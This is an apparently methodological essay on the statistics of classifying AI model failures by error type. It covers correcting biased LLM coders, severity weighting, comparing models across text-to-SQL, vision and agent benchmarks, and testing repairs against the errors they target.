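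Even a Wilson interval is too narrow when cases are related. Several of the text-to-SQL questions concern the same database, and a system that misunderstands one of its columns may get them all wrong. Suppose 100 failures come from 20 databases, five from each, and the correlation between failures from the same database is 0.3. The sample then carries about as much information as this many unrelated failures:

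100 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 45

The interval for an error type with a 20% share widens from 13–29% to 11–34%. The formula also assumes a simple random sample, so a capped sample needs to be weighted first, and its interval needs to account for the weights.

### Testing many types at once

A long taxonomy offers many chances to find a difference that isn't real. If two models are equally prone to all of 40 error types, and an analyst tests each type at the usual 5% level, two types will appear to differ on average. The chance of at least one false finding is about 87% if the tests are independent:

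1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

Comparing all four text-to-SQL systems in pairs would take 240 tests and produce about 12 false findings. Researchers would be tempted to report these because they could easily think of a reason why one model might be worse at `LIKE` and another at `HAVING`.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 240 tests would need a p-value below about 0.02%. When all the models answer the same questions, the tests are related, so this correction is stricter than necessary and can hide real differences. Arawjo's simulations support using the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for this, with at least 30 cases. An analyst can also choose a few error types to compare before looking at the counts, or look for differences in half of the failures and test them on the other half.

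### Errors by the coder

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but it does nothing about a coder who consistently applies a label too often. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. They give a formula for the effect of the model's mistakes, which applies equally to error types:

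measured share = *r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the true share, *r* is the coder's recall and *f* is its false positive rate, the proportion of cases without the error that it flags. If the true share and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged cases do not have the error.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

*s* = (measured share − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

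In the earlier example, a model coder with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% reported 84 cases in 1,000 failures instead of 40. The correction recovers the true share:

(0.084 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04

The effect can be as large in real data. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs. When the researchers adjusted for the errors human reviewers had found in its labels, the estimate fell to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

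The correction depends on accurate estimates of *r* and *f*. If people check 200 failures that don't contain the error and the coder flagged 10 of them, the 5% false positive rate has an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The corrected share in the example could then be anywhere from 0% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. They estimate both rates on a random sample of the content being measured, because conveniently chosen examples may be easier or harder to label. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the margin of error for the same estimate, assuming that the checked cases are separate from the ones being counted.

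Arawjo prefers a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form corrects the model's figure by the average difference between human and model labels. Suppose a model finds an error type in 30% of 2,000 failures. On a random 200 of them, it finds the type in 32%, while people find it in 24%. The corrected share is 30 − 8 = 22%. The model's labels still help, because they cover all 2,000 failures. If they match human labels moderately well, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1.5 times as many human labels alone. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels.

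Model labels need correcting even when they agree closely with people's labels. When Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with no real difference, uncorrected model labels produced too many false findings. For yes-or-no labels, these became less common as kappa rose but didn't disappear. For ratings on a five-point scale, they were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most papers would call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent coder adds little random noise, so even a slight bias in favour of one model's style looks like a real difference.

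### Distance from a correct answer

Counting error types doesn't show how much of an output is wrong. Ning and colleagues therefore also measured edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn a system's query into the reference query. DIN-SQL's query about high-definition television has a distance of one because its only difference from the reference is "Yes" instead of "yes".

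Of DIN-SQL's 304 failures, 58 (19.1%) were one edit from the reference query. The share was 19.6% for GAZP, 10.7% for SmBop and 4.0% for BRIDGE. Like error shares, these percentages can mislead because they are calculated from failures only. GAZP and DIN-SQL have similar percentages, but GAZP had 208 of these near misses. Repairing all of them would raise its accuracy from 53.6% to 62.7%, while repairing DIN-SQL's would raise its accuracy only from 86.7% to 89.2%.

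Ning and colleagues caution that the distances may be too large, because a query can often be made correct without matching the reference word for word. A short distance doesn't mean that a repair is easy, because someone without the reference query still has to find out which word is wrong. Edit distance doesn't count separate mistakes either. DIN-SQL's query about the students' games is two edits from the reference, one for the function with its column and one for the table, but the coders found three error types in it.

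Edit distance also counts every edit equally. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, examine this problem in systems that transcribe images of text. One system writes "strategicallv" for "strategically", and another writes "ACFD" for an agency called AGFD. Each gets one character wrong, but a reader can easily correct the first mistake and has no way of noticing the second. Nguyen and Zang had a language model rate each edit from 0, for a cosmetic change, to 1, for text that reads perfectly but is false. They added up these ratings instead of counting the edits. For one 35-character line with six edits, the ordinary error rate was 17.1% and the weighted rate was 5.4%.

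The ratings worked well for deciding which errors to check first. By readers' own ratings, the 10% of edits that the model rated most severe contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the 10% that readers rated most severe. But for whole transcriptions, a score that simply ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation matched readers' ratings at least as well as the weighted score.

### Frequency is not cost

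The most common error type is often not the most harmful. In TRAIL, the largest group was errors in agents' output, and annotators rated about 44% of these as low impact. Failures of outside services were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues note that they can be catastrophic because agents often cannot recover from them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which medical notes written by language models had an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. But 44% of the hallucinations were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. A developer would need to know the share of omissions that were this serious before deciding which to fix first.

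Models that make the same number of errors can still differ in how severe those errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored answers to factual questions from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. Among the more severe errors, though, DeepSeek's count fell more slowly as severity rose, by a factor of about 4.5 per point on the scale, compared with about 13 for Ministral.

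Those factors come from a fitted curve, and the method is fragile. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, the ranking of the 21 models changed almost completely (a rank correlation of 0.16). The factors also had little relation to a simpler measure, the share of errors scoring 3 or more once the slightest errors were excluded. A simple count of severe errors is easier to check and doesn't depend on a fitted curve.

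To combine frequency and severity in one figure, an analyst can give each level a weight. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for grading translations, counts a minor error as 1, a major error as 5 and a critical error as 25, then calculates

score = 100 × (1 − total weight ÷ number of words)

with a minimum of zero. In a translation of 100 words, ten minor errors give a score of 90 and one critical error gives 75.

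The weights are a judgment about harm, and they can change which model ranks better. Suppose model A makes 40 minor errors, and model B makes 10 minor errors and one critical one. With these weights, A has an error score of 40 and B has 35, so B ranks better. If a critical error counted as 50, B's score would be 60 and A would rank better. A study should publish the number of errors at each severity level so that a hospital and a games company can apply different weights.

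Severity ratings need the same checks as other labels. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to score each error in an agent's trace from 0 to 10. This is practical for long traces, but a model's severity ratings can differ from a person's. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), mistakes about colour lowered people's quality ratings by 20 points more than mistakes about age did, while GPT-4o rated the two about the same.

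### A results table

The following table is for an invented agent that attempted 1,000 tasks and failed 200. Coders read all 200 failures and recorded every error type in each. The brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

| Error type | Failures with it | Error share | Tasks where it could occur | Error rate | Severe cases | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output format | 80 | 40% (33–47%) | 1,000 | 8% (6–10%) | 0 | 0.88 |
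| Calculation error | 60 | 30% (24–37%) | 400 | 15% (12–19%) | 6 | 0.74 |
| Overwrites the wrong file | 12 | 6% (3–10%) | 20 | 60% (39–78%) | 12 | 0.91 |

- **Failures with it** shows how much evidence there is. It also gives the most that a repair could gain. Correcting every format error would fix at most 80 tasks, and fewer if some of those failures contain other errors.
- **Error share** answers what a developer will find when reading this agent's failures. It is a poor basis for comparing agents.
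- **Tasks where it could occur** shows how often the benchmark tests for the error. Only 20 tasks required the agent to replace a file, so the low share of file errors reflects the choice of tasks.
- **Error rate** answers how likely the agent is to make the mistake when the situation arises. This is the column to use for comparing agents, or for predicting results on a different mix of tasks.
- **Severe cases** answers where the harm is. Format errors are the most common type and none was severe, whereas every overwritten file was.
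- **Agreement** shows how far the count depends on who did the coding. If a language model assigned the labels, its precision and recall for each type belong here too, with the corrected share beside the raw one.

The text around the table should give the total numbers of tasks and failures, the number of benchmark defects removed, the sampling method and any weights. It should also state whether a failure could have several labels and how many error types the analyst tested, including those that showed no difference.

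## What error types add to an accuracy score

Coding failures by type takes much more work than calculating accuracy, so it is worth doing only if it reveals something that neither the score nor a simpler breakdown of the score would show.

### When scores are near the ceiling

When several models score almost 100%, their scores barely distinguish them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

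Repetition separated the models better. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three close variants. To get credit for a family, a model had to answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. The five leaders averaged 85.8% on this test. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families:

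0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

Its mistakes must therefore have clustered in about ten of the 136 families. All five leading models also solved every family at least once, so most of these failures look like lapses in something the models can do.

None of these findings required reading the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also report that visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers, but this seems to be a count by kind of question, not a result of coding the answers. The researchers started from elementary failures that people had shared on social media, expanded these into 500 trial prompts, and clustered the prompts by the skills they required. This gave 23 abilities, of which 20 remain in the benchmark. They then wrote each seed question to test a single ability, so that a wrong answer would indicate a failure in that ability. Faisal divides the 73% further into positions, directions and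 paths (31% of wrong answers), counting (23%) and the rest, which also seem to be kinds of question.

A model can fail in several ways on a question that tests one ability. In one question, the model must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and the correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. A model that lists the colors of the second letters has picked the wrong letters, while a model that calls the yellow letter green has misread a color. Both errors would count as failures of color identification.

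The 73% is also a share of errors, so it depends on the mix of questions. If 73% of the questions tested vision, visual questions would be no harder than the others. If 40% did, models would be about four times as likely to get a visual question wrong as a non-visual one. And if the figure pools all 18 models, most of the wrong answers came from the weaker ones, the worst of which earned credit for only 18.6% of families. The developers of GPT-6.2 Astra would want that model's own mix of errors, but ten difficult families are too few to give reliable percentages.

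*JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, classifies the answers themselves. Its classifier reads the question, the answer key and the response, and picks the first error that derailed the response. There are six primary causes, one of which, "grading artifact", is for correct answers that the grader marked wrong. The most common cause overall was knowledge, meaning that the model lacked or misstated the fact or rule in question. That suggests letting models look things up, and every model did improve when it could search the web and run commands:

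| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Share of lost marks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 48% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5 recovered far less than the other models, perhaps because few of its failures came from missing knowledge, or because it searched badly. We might be able to tell which from a breakdown of Fable's own failures, but not from the most common cause of failure across all the models.

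### Whether models fail on the same questions

Analysts can use the grades alone to check whether models fail on the same questions. DIN-SQL with GPT-4 got 304 queries wrong, and for 280 of them (92.1%), at least one of the three other text-to-SQL systems was also wrong. Ning and colleagues conclude that different models tend to make errors on the same questions.

Some of that overlap was inevitable, because the other systems failed so often. Even if their failures had been unrelated to DIN-SQL's and to one another, at least one of the three would have failed any given question 73% of the time:

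1 − (0.812 × 0.627 × 0.536) ≈ 0.73

| System | Failures | Share that another system also failed | Share expected if failures were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL with GPT-4 | 304 | 92.1% | 73% |
| SmBop | 431 | 82.4% | 71% |
| BRIDGE | 853 | 84.4% | 62% |
| GAZP | 1,062 | 70.6% | 56% |

The questions that all four systems failed are better evidence for the conclusion. If the systems' failures had been unrelated, all four would have failed about 10 of the 2,288 questions, but they all failed 129.

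The question about membership levels, whose reference query is doubtful, is one of the 129, and others may be defective too. When models also give the same answer, the reference is often wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The answer key was wrong in 63 of the 69 disputed cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases.

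### Whether they fail for the same reason

Ning and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap of error types on the 129 questions that all four systems failed, counting a type as shared only if all four systems had it. The four had errors in exactly the same parts of the query on 10 questions (7.8%) and exactly the same kinds of misunderstanding on 8 (6.2%). On about a quarter of the questions, the four had no erroneous part, or no kind of misunderstanding, in common. The researchers conclude that models tend to make different errors even when they fail the same questions.

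The 7.8% must refer to the 13 query parts, not the 40 detailed error types. Each of the 40 types belongs to one kind of misunderstanding, so systems with identical types would also have identical misunderstandings, and the 6.2% for identical misunderstandings could not be smaller than the figure for identical types. For the same reason, the four systems had identical detailed types on at most eight questions.

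A benchmark of visual questions appears to show the opposite. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about things people can infer from images and videos but can't see in them directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 assign a primary cause to each of 8,573 failures by 24 models, using a list of 11 causes and a label for answers that didn't commit to anything. Five or more models failed on 503 of the questions, and on the median one of these, 80% of the models that failed did so for the same cause. The cause depended strongly on the kind of question and hardly at all on the model.

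Much of the gap between 7.8% and 80% comes from how the two studies count. Ning and colleagues gave each query every label that applied and looked for a complete match among four systems. Guo and colleagues gave each failure one label and measured the largest group of models that shared a label. Even if each of four systems independently had an 80% chance of making the most common error on a question, all four would make it only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

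The three questions that Ning and colleagues print in full show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Question | Jaccard, 13 query parts | Jaccard, 6 misunderstandings | Jaccard, 40 error types | Systems sharing the most common of the 40 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games played for all students | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Different membership levels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Channels with high-definition TV | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

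On the television question, all four systems put a wrong value in `WHERE`, so their errors match perfectly on the broad categories, but no single detailed type covers all four queries. On the membership question, all four queries share a function error, but two also lack `DISTINCT`, which halves the overlap. If the coders had allowed only one label per query, they could have chosen the function error and reported complete agreement.

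The two percentages therefore don't show that vision models' errors are more alike than those of text-to-SQL systems. To compare them, someone would have to give each failed query a primary label and measure the largest group, as Guo and colleagues did.

Their median of 80% is still far more than chance would produce. A question in their study had about 16 failures on average. If the causes had fallen at random in their overall proportions, the largest group with the same cause would typically have contained four or five of the 16, or less than a third. The median rises to 90% when Guo and colleagues sort the 11 causes into three families, but this is not much stronger evidence than the 80%. Two of the families cover 94% of all failures, so chance alone would put nearly 60% of a question's failures into one family.

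The labelling may have raised both figures. Claude Opus 5 labelled the errors using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without the picture or the model's reasoning. One question asks whether the letter T in a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. The reference answer is no, so practically every model that failed must have answered yes. One may have ignored the distance between the two signs while another mistook the position of the letter, but their answers would look much the same, so Claude would probably assign them the same cause. Guo and colleagues report that three models agreed on over 95% of the grades, which supports the judgment that the answers were wrong but not the causes Claude assigned.

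Counting error types can show where one model's lead comes from, though it won't help much in choosing a model if the mix of types hardly differs between models. In TuringSpace, the benchmark of visual puzzles, GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Ding and colleagues found that perception errors account for 39 of Argon's 56 extra failures, and concluded that Astra leads mainly by reading the screen better. The evidence for this is modest, because perception errors make up 57% of all the failures in the study. At that rate, about 32 of the 56 extra failures would be perception errors even if Astra were better at everything to the same degree.

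### Splitting accuracy by kind of question

Labeling the questions instead of the answers is an easier way to break down an accuracy score. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides 2,876 visual questions into seven categories and 21 abilities, including counting, line tracing and character recognition. It includes a question only if three people all answered it correctly, the picture alone supported a single answer, and nobody could work out the answer from the text. Eight models had three tries at each question and needed only one correct answer to get credit for it.

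GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions and Qwen-3.8-Max 63.9%, but breaking the scores down by task shows more than these close totals do. Qwen was better at recognizing text (62.7% against 58.0%), while Astra scored 83.4% at telling fine details apart. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

Labeling takes little work because one label per question was enough to break down about 69,000 answers, and researchers can reuse the labels for every later model. Splitting the scores by label also counts correct answers, so it gives an error rate directly. But some groups are small. The scores for basic object recognition are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that this group has only ten questions. If so, Astra's 90% there has a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%.

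A low score on counting doesn't show why models count badly. One question asks how many eggs three trays can hold, and a model could get it wrong by overlooking a tray, misreading the number of hollows in one, or counting the eggs instead of the spaces. Su and colleagues also resized the pictures for some models but not others, which may have removed details that a model needed. They acknowledge that failures on their benchmark do not establish causes, and that finding out whether more training data would close a gap requires a training experiment.

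*Humanity's Sixth Sense* has both kinds of label, so it shows how far the kind of question predicts the error:

| Kind of question | Most common causes of failure |
|---|---|
| Would this object fit or work here? | Misjudged size, distance or fit (62%) |
| What will happen next? | Misread which way something faces (42%) |
| Who has which social role, or what do the norms require? | Misidentified an object, person or role (40%); missed the decisive cue (36%) |

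The kind of question is almost as informative as the error type in the first row, but it could be misleading in the second. For example, one question asks what a fish will hit if it keeps swimming. GPT-6 Astra named a rock formation, but according to the reference answer the fish was pointing down at the sand. Training on predictions might not help a model that gets the fish's direction wrong.

The third row matters most for the claim that error types add something. Questions about social understanding were the hardest of the four broad groups, with an average accuracy of 24.4% compared with 34.1% for the rest. But on questions about roles and norms, Guo and colleagues attribute only 11% of failures to misreading an intention, feeling or relationship. A developer who saw only the accuracy scores wouldn't know this and might collect examples of human motives and etiquette. When asked who would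 be served next at an ice-cream stand, GPT-6 Astra chose a woman whom, according to the reference answer, the staff were already serving. The labels don't fully show whether such a mistake is visual or social, because one category covers objects, people and roles. A developer would still benefit from reading some of these failures before buying training data.

Some errors have nothing to do with the ability a question tests. *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) gives vision models multiple-choice questions about radio fields. Twelve of the 14 open models each chose a single option letter for more than a third of their answers, although the correct answers were spread almost evenly over the letters. This preference caused about a third of the open models' errors, and sorting errors by the ability tested would have counted them as failures to understand radio fields. Counting the letters was enough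 to find the preference. Fine-tuning removed it in one model, but that model then answered "No" to every question in one group, which produced 17.8% of its remaining errors.

Other errors recur in many subjects, so a split by subject spreads them across several scores. Two such types in ErrorAtlas, the fixed list derived from 83 models' failures, are leaving out required details and misreading the question. A model loses a mark in mathematics if it finds three solutions to an equation but reports only one, and loses a mark in medicine if it leaves out a drug's inactive ingredients. Accuracy by subject would show these as unrelated weaknesses, but grouping the answers by error type shows that both are omissions. But ErrorAtlas can't show how serious omission is for a particular model, because its ranking pools models that differ greatly in ability.

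| | Accuracy by kind of question | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Work required | One label per question, reusable for later models | At least one label per failed answer, and more for each new model |
| Main result | Where a model does badly | What its mistakes look like |
| Finding an unexpected problem | Only if it falls mostly on one kind of question | Possible if the coders can add categories |
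| Main risk | Mistaking a hard topic for a missing ability | Mistaking the coder's guess for a cause |

Neither method proves a cause. Splitting accuracy first and then coding failures from the weakest groups combines their strengths at a moderate cost.

### Objections to taxonomies

Taxonomies differ so much between papers that their results are hard to compare or combine. Reasoning errors account for 35.5% of failures in TuringSpace but only 5% in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where Guo and colleagues put another 41% in a separate category for missing or misreading something the scene only implies, such as a motive or a hidden quantity. Another researcher might count some or all of these as reasoning errors, which would raise the 5% to as much as 46%. These differences are less of a problem within a study, where one set of definitions applies to every model. Researchers can also publish the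 labelled outputs so that others can sort them again under their own categories.

Taxonomies also go out of date as models change. The text-to-SQL counts describe outdated systems. *Humanity's First Exam* included an easy question only if at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got it wrong, and by November the best models were missing only a few percent of these questions. Accuracy scores go out of date just as fast, however, and the categories may remain useful longer than the counts. In TuringSpace, misjudged depth was the leading cause of failure for all three models, accounting for 34% to 46% of each model's failures. A team can keep such a category and recount it for each new model, as long as coders are still allowed to report errors that fit none of the existing categories.

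Few decisions require coding everything, which can be expensive. The percentages for counting in *HumanSightBench* are consistent with a group of 131 questions, 95 of which GPT-6 Astra failed on all three tries. A person who spent five minutes reading one answer to each failed question would finish in about eight hours. That would be a modest expense for a company to take on before commissioning a new set of training pictures. The reader may be able to stop sooner if the first 30 answers all show the same mistake.

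A harder objection to answer is that the mix of errors depends on the benchmark's questions. Guo and colleagues excluded questions that need calculation or specialist knowledge, so their results can't show how often models make errors in either. Knowledge errors are the most common type in *JFinBench* because certification exams test knowledge. Accuracy also depends on the questions, but readers can forget this more easily when they see a phrase such as "the main cause of failure". Even error rates don't cover situations that the benchmark never tests, so a company that wants to know how a model will fail its customers has to code failures from its own use of the model.

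### Decisions that error types could change

For many choices between models, an overall accuracy score or a separate score for each kind of question is enough. A company that wants to read scanned text could prefer Qwen-3.8-Max to GPT-6 Astra based on their scores on *HumanSightBench*'s text questions, then try both on its own documents. It would need to know which types of errors each model makes if one model's mistakes did more harm or were harder to notice than the other's.

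Error types can change a decision about whether to pay for tools. Guo and colleagues ran four models on 387 of their questions, once with a single call and once inside agent software that let the models inspect the picture again. Accuracy over the four rose from 39.0% to 51.0%. With the Claude Code software, the gain was 16 to 21 points, but the models used 12 to 14 times as many thinking tokens. Claude Opus 5 labelled the failures from both runs:

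| Cause | Failures, single call | Failures with tools | Single-call failures that the tools corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the decisive cue | 154 | 110 | 34% |
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 | 35% |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 | 39% |
| Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 | 24% |
| All causes | 944 | 759 | — |

The tools were worth considering for a model that misses details. They did not change the total number of depth failures, the fourth cause, perhaps because zooming in on a flat picture adds no depth information. A team building a robot that has to judge depth might buy a second camera instead. The last column shows that the tools corrected about 24 of the 102 depth failures, but roughly as many new failures received the same label.

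Knowing the error types could also help a benchmark's owners decide whether to retire it. If most of the remaining failures are lapses on easy questions, running each question several times keeps the benchmark useful after single-try scores reach 98%. If most are grading artifacts, the owners need to correct the answer key. Until they do, a higher score may mean only that a model has learned to match the key's mistakes.

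Finally, error types help show whether one system can check another. If someone always knew which of the four text-to-SQL systems to trust, only the 129 questions that all four got wrong would remain, and accuracy would rise from DIN-SQL's 86.7% to 94.4%. In practice, a company would probably compare the systems' results and send disagreements to a person. That works when the systems fail in different ways, as they did on most of the 129, but not when they make the same mistake, as BRIDGE and GAZP did when they wrote the same wrong query about the students' games. Grades alone can't distinguish these cases, because both systems are marked wrong either way. Comparing the outputs shows whether a disagreement would have flagged the error, and the error types show which mistakes the systems are likely to share.

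## From error types to repairs

The name of an error type often implies a cause. A developer who reads "calculation error" will probably give the model a calculator, which won't help if the model misread a number. The implied cause is only a hypothesis until someone changes it and checks whether the model still makes the error.

A repair tests a hypothesis about what causes the errors if the hypothesis makes a prediction about the repair that could turn out wrong. If poor arithmetic causes the failures, giving the model a calculator should reduce calculation errors and raise accuracy. An equally large change that doesn't affect arithmetic should help less. This comparison is needed because extra training or a second attempt often improves results somewhat, whatever caused the errors.

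### Skipped reasoning when text becomes an image

*Reading, Not Thinking* followed its error analysis with a repair. Seven models answered the same questions as ordinary text and as pictures of that text. Some of the largest drops in accuracy with pictures were on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, where Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 93.6% to 30.7%. The researchers concluded that models can read the pictures but tend to skip the working and jump to an answer.

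Part of their evidence is a change in the mix of errors. With images, calculation errors rose from 11.1% to 16.7% of failures and format errors from 5.9% to 8.0%, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. The researchers inferred that images do not impair a model's knowledge or logic.

That inference doesn't follow, because an error type can keep the same share of failures while its number grows. Qwen3-VL-8B failed about 85 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions as text and about 914 as images. If factual errors had made up 10% of its failures both times, their number would have risen from about 9 to 91. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, its failures rose by about a third, so an unchanged share would mean about a third more factual errors. We would expect constant shares if images made factual errors more common in proportion to all the others. We can't tell from the published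 counts how many factual errors there were, because the study capped the number of failures it coded.

The shorter answers described earlier are better evidence. With images, Qwen3-VL-8B's average answer length fell from 618 characters to 32, and Pixtral's fell from 115 to 23, leaving little room for reasoning steps. But short answers could accompany low accuracy without causing it, so the researchers tried to restore the missing reasoning.

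The researchers used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The model first solved GSM8K's training problems as text. The researchers kept the solutions that reached the right answer, paired each with a picture of its problem, and trained the model to write that solution from the picture. In the main version, they adjusted only the language part of the model. They did not change its vision encoder, which converts an image into a form the language part can process. Training on about 7,000 examples took roughly two hours on one graphics processor.

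| Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.6% | 30.7% |
| After training the language part | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| After training the vision encoder | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| After training both | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| After training both, with wrong solutions included | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| No training, but the model transcribes the image and then solves the transcript | — | 94.8% |

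The model could already solve these problems as text, so the training did not need to teach it mathematics. Training on MMLU questions rather than GSM8K problems still reduced the gap between its text and image performance on GSM8K from 62.9 to 8.6 points.

The last row shows that the model could read the pictures, since it solved 94.8% of the problems from its own transcripts. Transcribing first is also a repair that needs no training, but it doesn't suit every model. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% when it answered directly from the images and only 68.2% when it had to transcribe them first.

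Training the vision encoder raised accuracy by 55 points, compared with 62 for training the language part. This result fits the researchers' explanation less well, because training the encoder should do little if the whole problem is that the language part tends not to reason. Both kinds of training paired the pictures with full solutions, so the encoder may have adapted in a way that prompts the language part to write out the steps. The appearance of the text also matters, since changing the font alone moved accuracy by up to 47 points.

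A more direct test would be to train the model on the same pictures with only the final answers, giving it as much practice with images but none in writing out the steps. If its accuracy stayed low, that would be strong evidence that it needed the written steps. The paper asserts that final answers alone are not enough, but its published comparisons don't include this test. Recoding the 96 or so failures that remained after training would also show whether calculation errors had become rarer.

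The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully establish causation and that each training result comes from a single run. Still, skipped reasoning is the most likely main cause of this model's drop on GSM8K. The answer lengths and the training result support that conclusion, while the error shares add little support.

### Tools that did not fit the errors

Ning and colleagues studied whether people could repair a model's errors. They gave 26 participants, from SQL novices to experienced users, failed queries from SmBop, BRIDGE and GAZP. For each query, the software randomly offered either direct editing alone or one of three tools. Each participant worked for 45 minutes.

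| Method | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair | Participants who ranked it most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 seconds | 7 |
| DIY, which explains the query step by step and offers replacement names in a menu | 56% | 111 seconds | 13 |
| SQLVis, which draws the query as a graph | 60% | 116 seconds | 5 |
| MISP, a chatbot that revises the query | 53% | 129 seconds | 1 |

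Neither accuracy (p = 0.82) nor overall time (p = 0.52) differed significantly between methods. Ning and colleagues conclude that existing tools are not very effective for these errors, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Participants completed 22 queries on average, or about 143 per method in total. At that sample size, a 95% interval for SQLVis's accuracy advantage over direct editing runs from about −6 to +16 percentage points.

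The counting method probably also favoured direct editing. When participants ignored the tool they were offered, the researchers counted the query under direct editing. Experienced users ignored DIY and SQLVis on about half of the queries where they were offered, while other participants did so on only 10% to 16%. The direct-editing results therefore included extra queries from the most skilled participants. Comparing queries by the method offered, whether or not the participant used it, would have avoided this problem.

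The taxonomy helps explain why DIY did so little for accuracy. DIY's menu let users replace one table or column name with another, but not add, delete or rearrange parts of a query. Missing or redundant clauses and keywords occurred in 25% of SmBop's failures, 29% of BRIDGE's and 41% of GAZP's. Comparing the tool's functions with these counts would have shown this mismatch before the study began. Most participants found DIY's explanations useful for locating errors, but half did not find the tool useful for correcting them. The chatbot sometimes added errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in `SELECT`, it also changed the column in `JOIN`.

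No tool did significantly better than the others on any of the 11 groups of errors the researchers tested. The paper also reports that people were best at repairing value errors, with 61% correct, but another of its tables gives 33% for the same group. These figures are too inconsistent to show which error types people can repair.

Ning and colleagues' study of attention gives even less guidance on repairs. It found that the words with the most influence on SmBop's output matched the experts' choices less closely when its query was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match ranged from 0.19 for `LIMIT` errors to 0.34 for `LIKE` errors, but the differences between error types were not significant. This may be because the study had only 40 failures to divide among 13 parts of a query. A confusing question could also draw the model's attention to the wrong words while causing the error in some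 other way. Ning and colleagues suggest letting users redirect the model's attention. Rerunning the model after that change would test whether attention is the cause.

### Repairing a team of agents

Developers can change more things in a multi-agent system, such as the agents' instructions, their access to information and the checks on their work. Cemri and colleagues used MAST, their taxonomy of multi-agent failures, to choose repairs for ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. Clearer role specifications raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that adding a check against the overall objective raised it by 15.6 points. Buteau notes in *multi agent systems fail like organizations* that the researchers also measured whether the mix of failures had changed, which can't be determined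 from the success rate alone.

Later reports of larger gains are hard to compare with these. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt changes bring improvements of at most about 15.6%, while structural changes bring up to 53%. Structural changes include adding an agent that reminds the others of the current state, or a program that decides when they must stop. But the 15.6% appears to be ChatDev's gain from the added check, so it doesn't measure the limits of better prompts.

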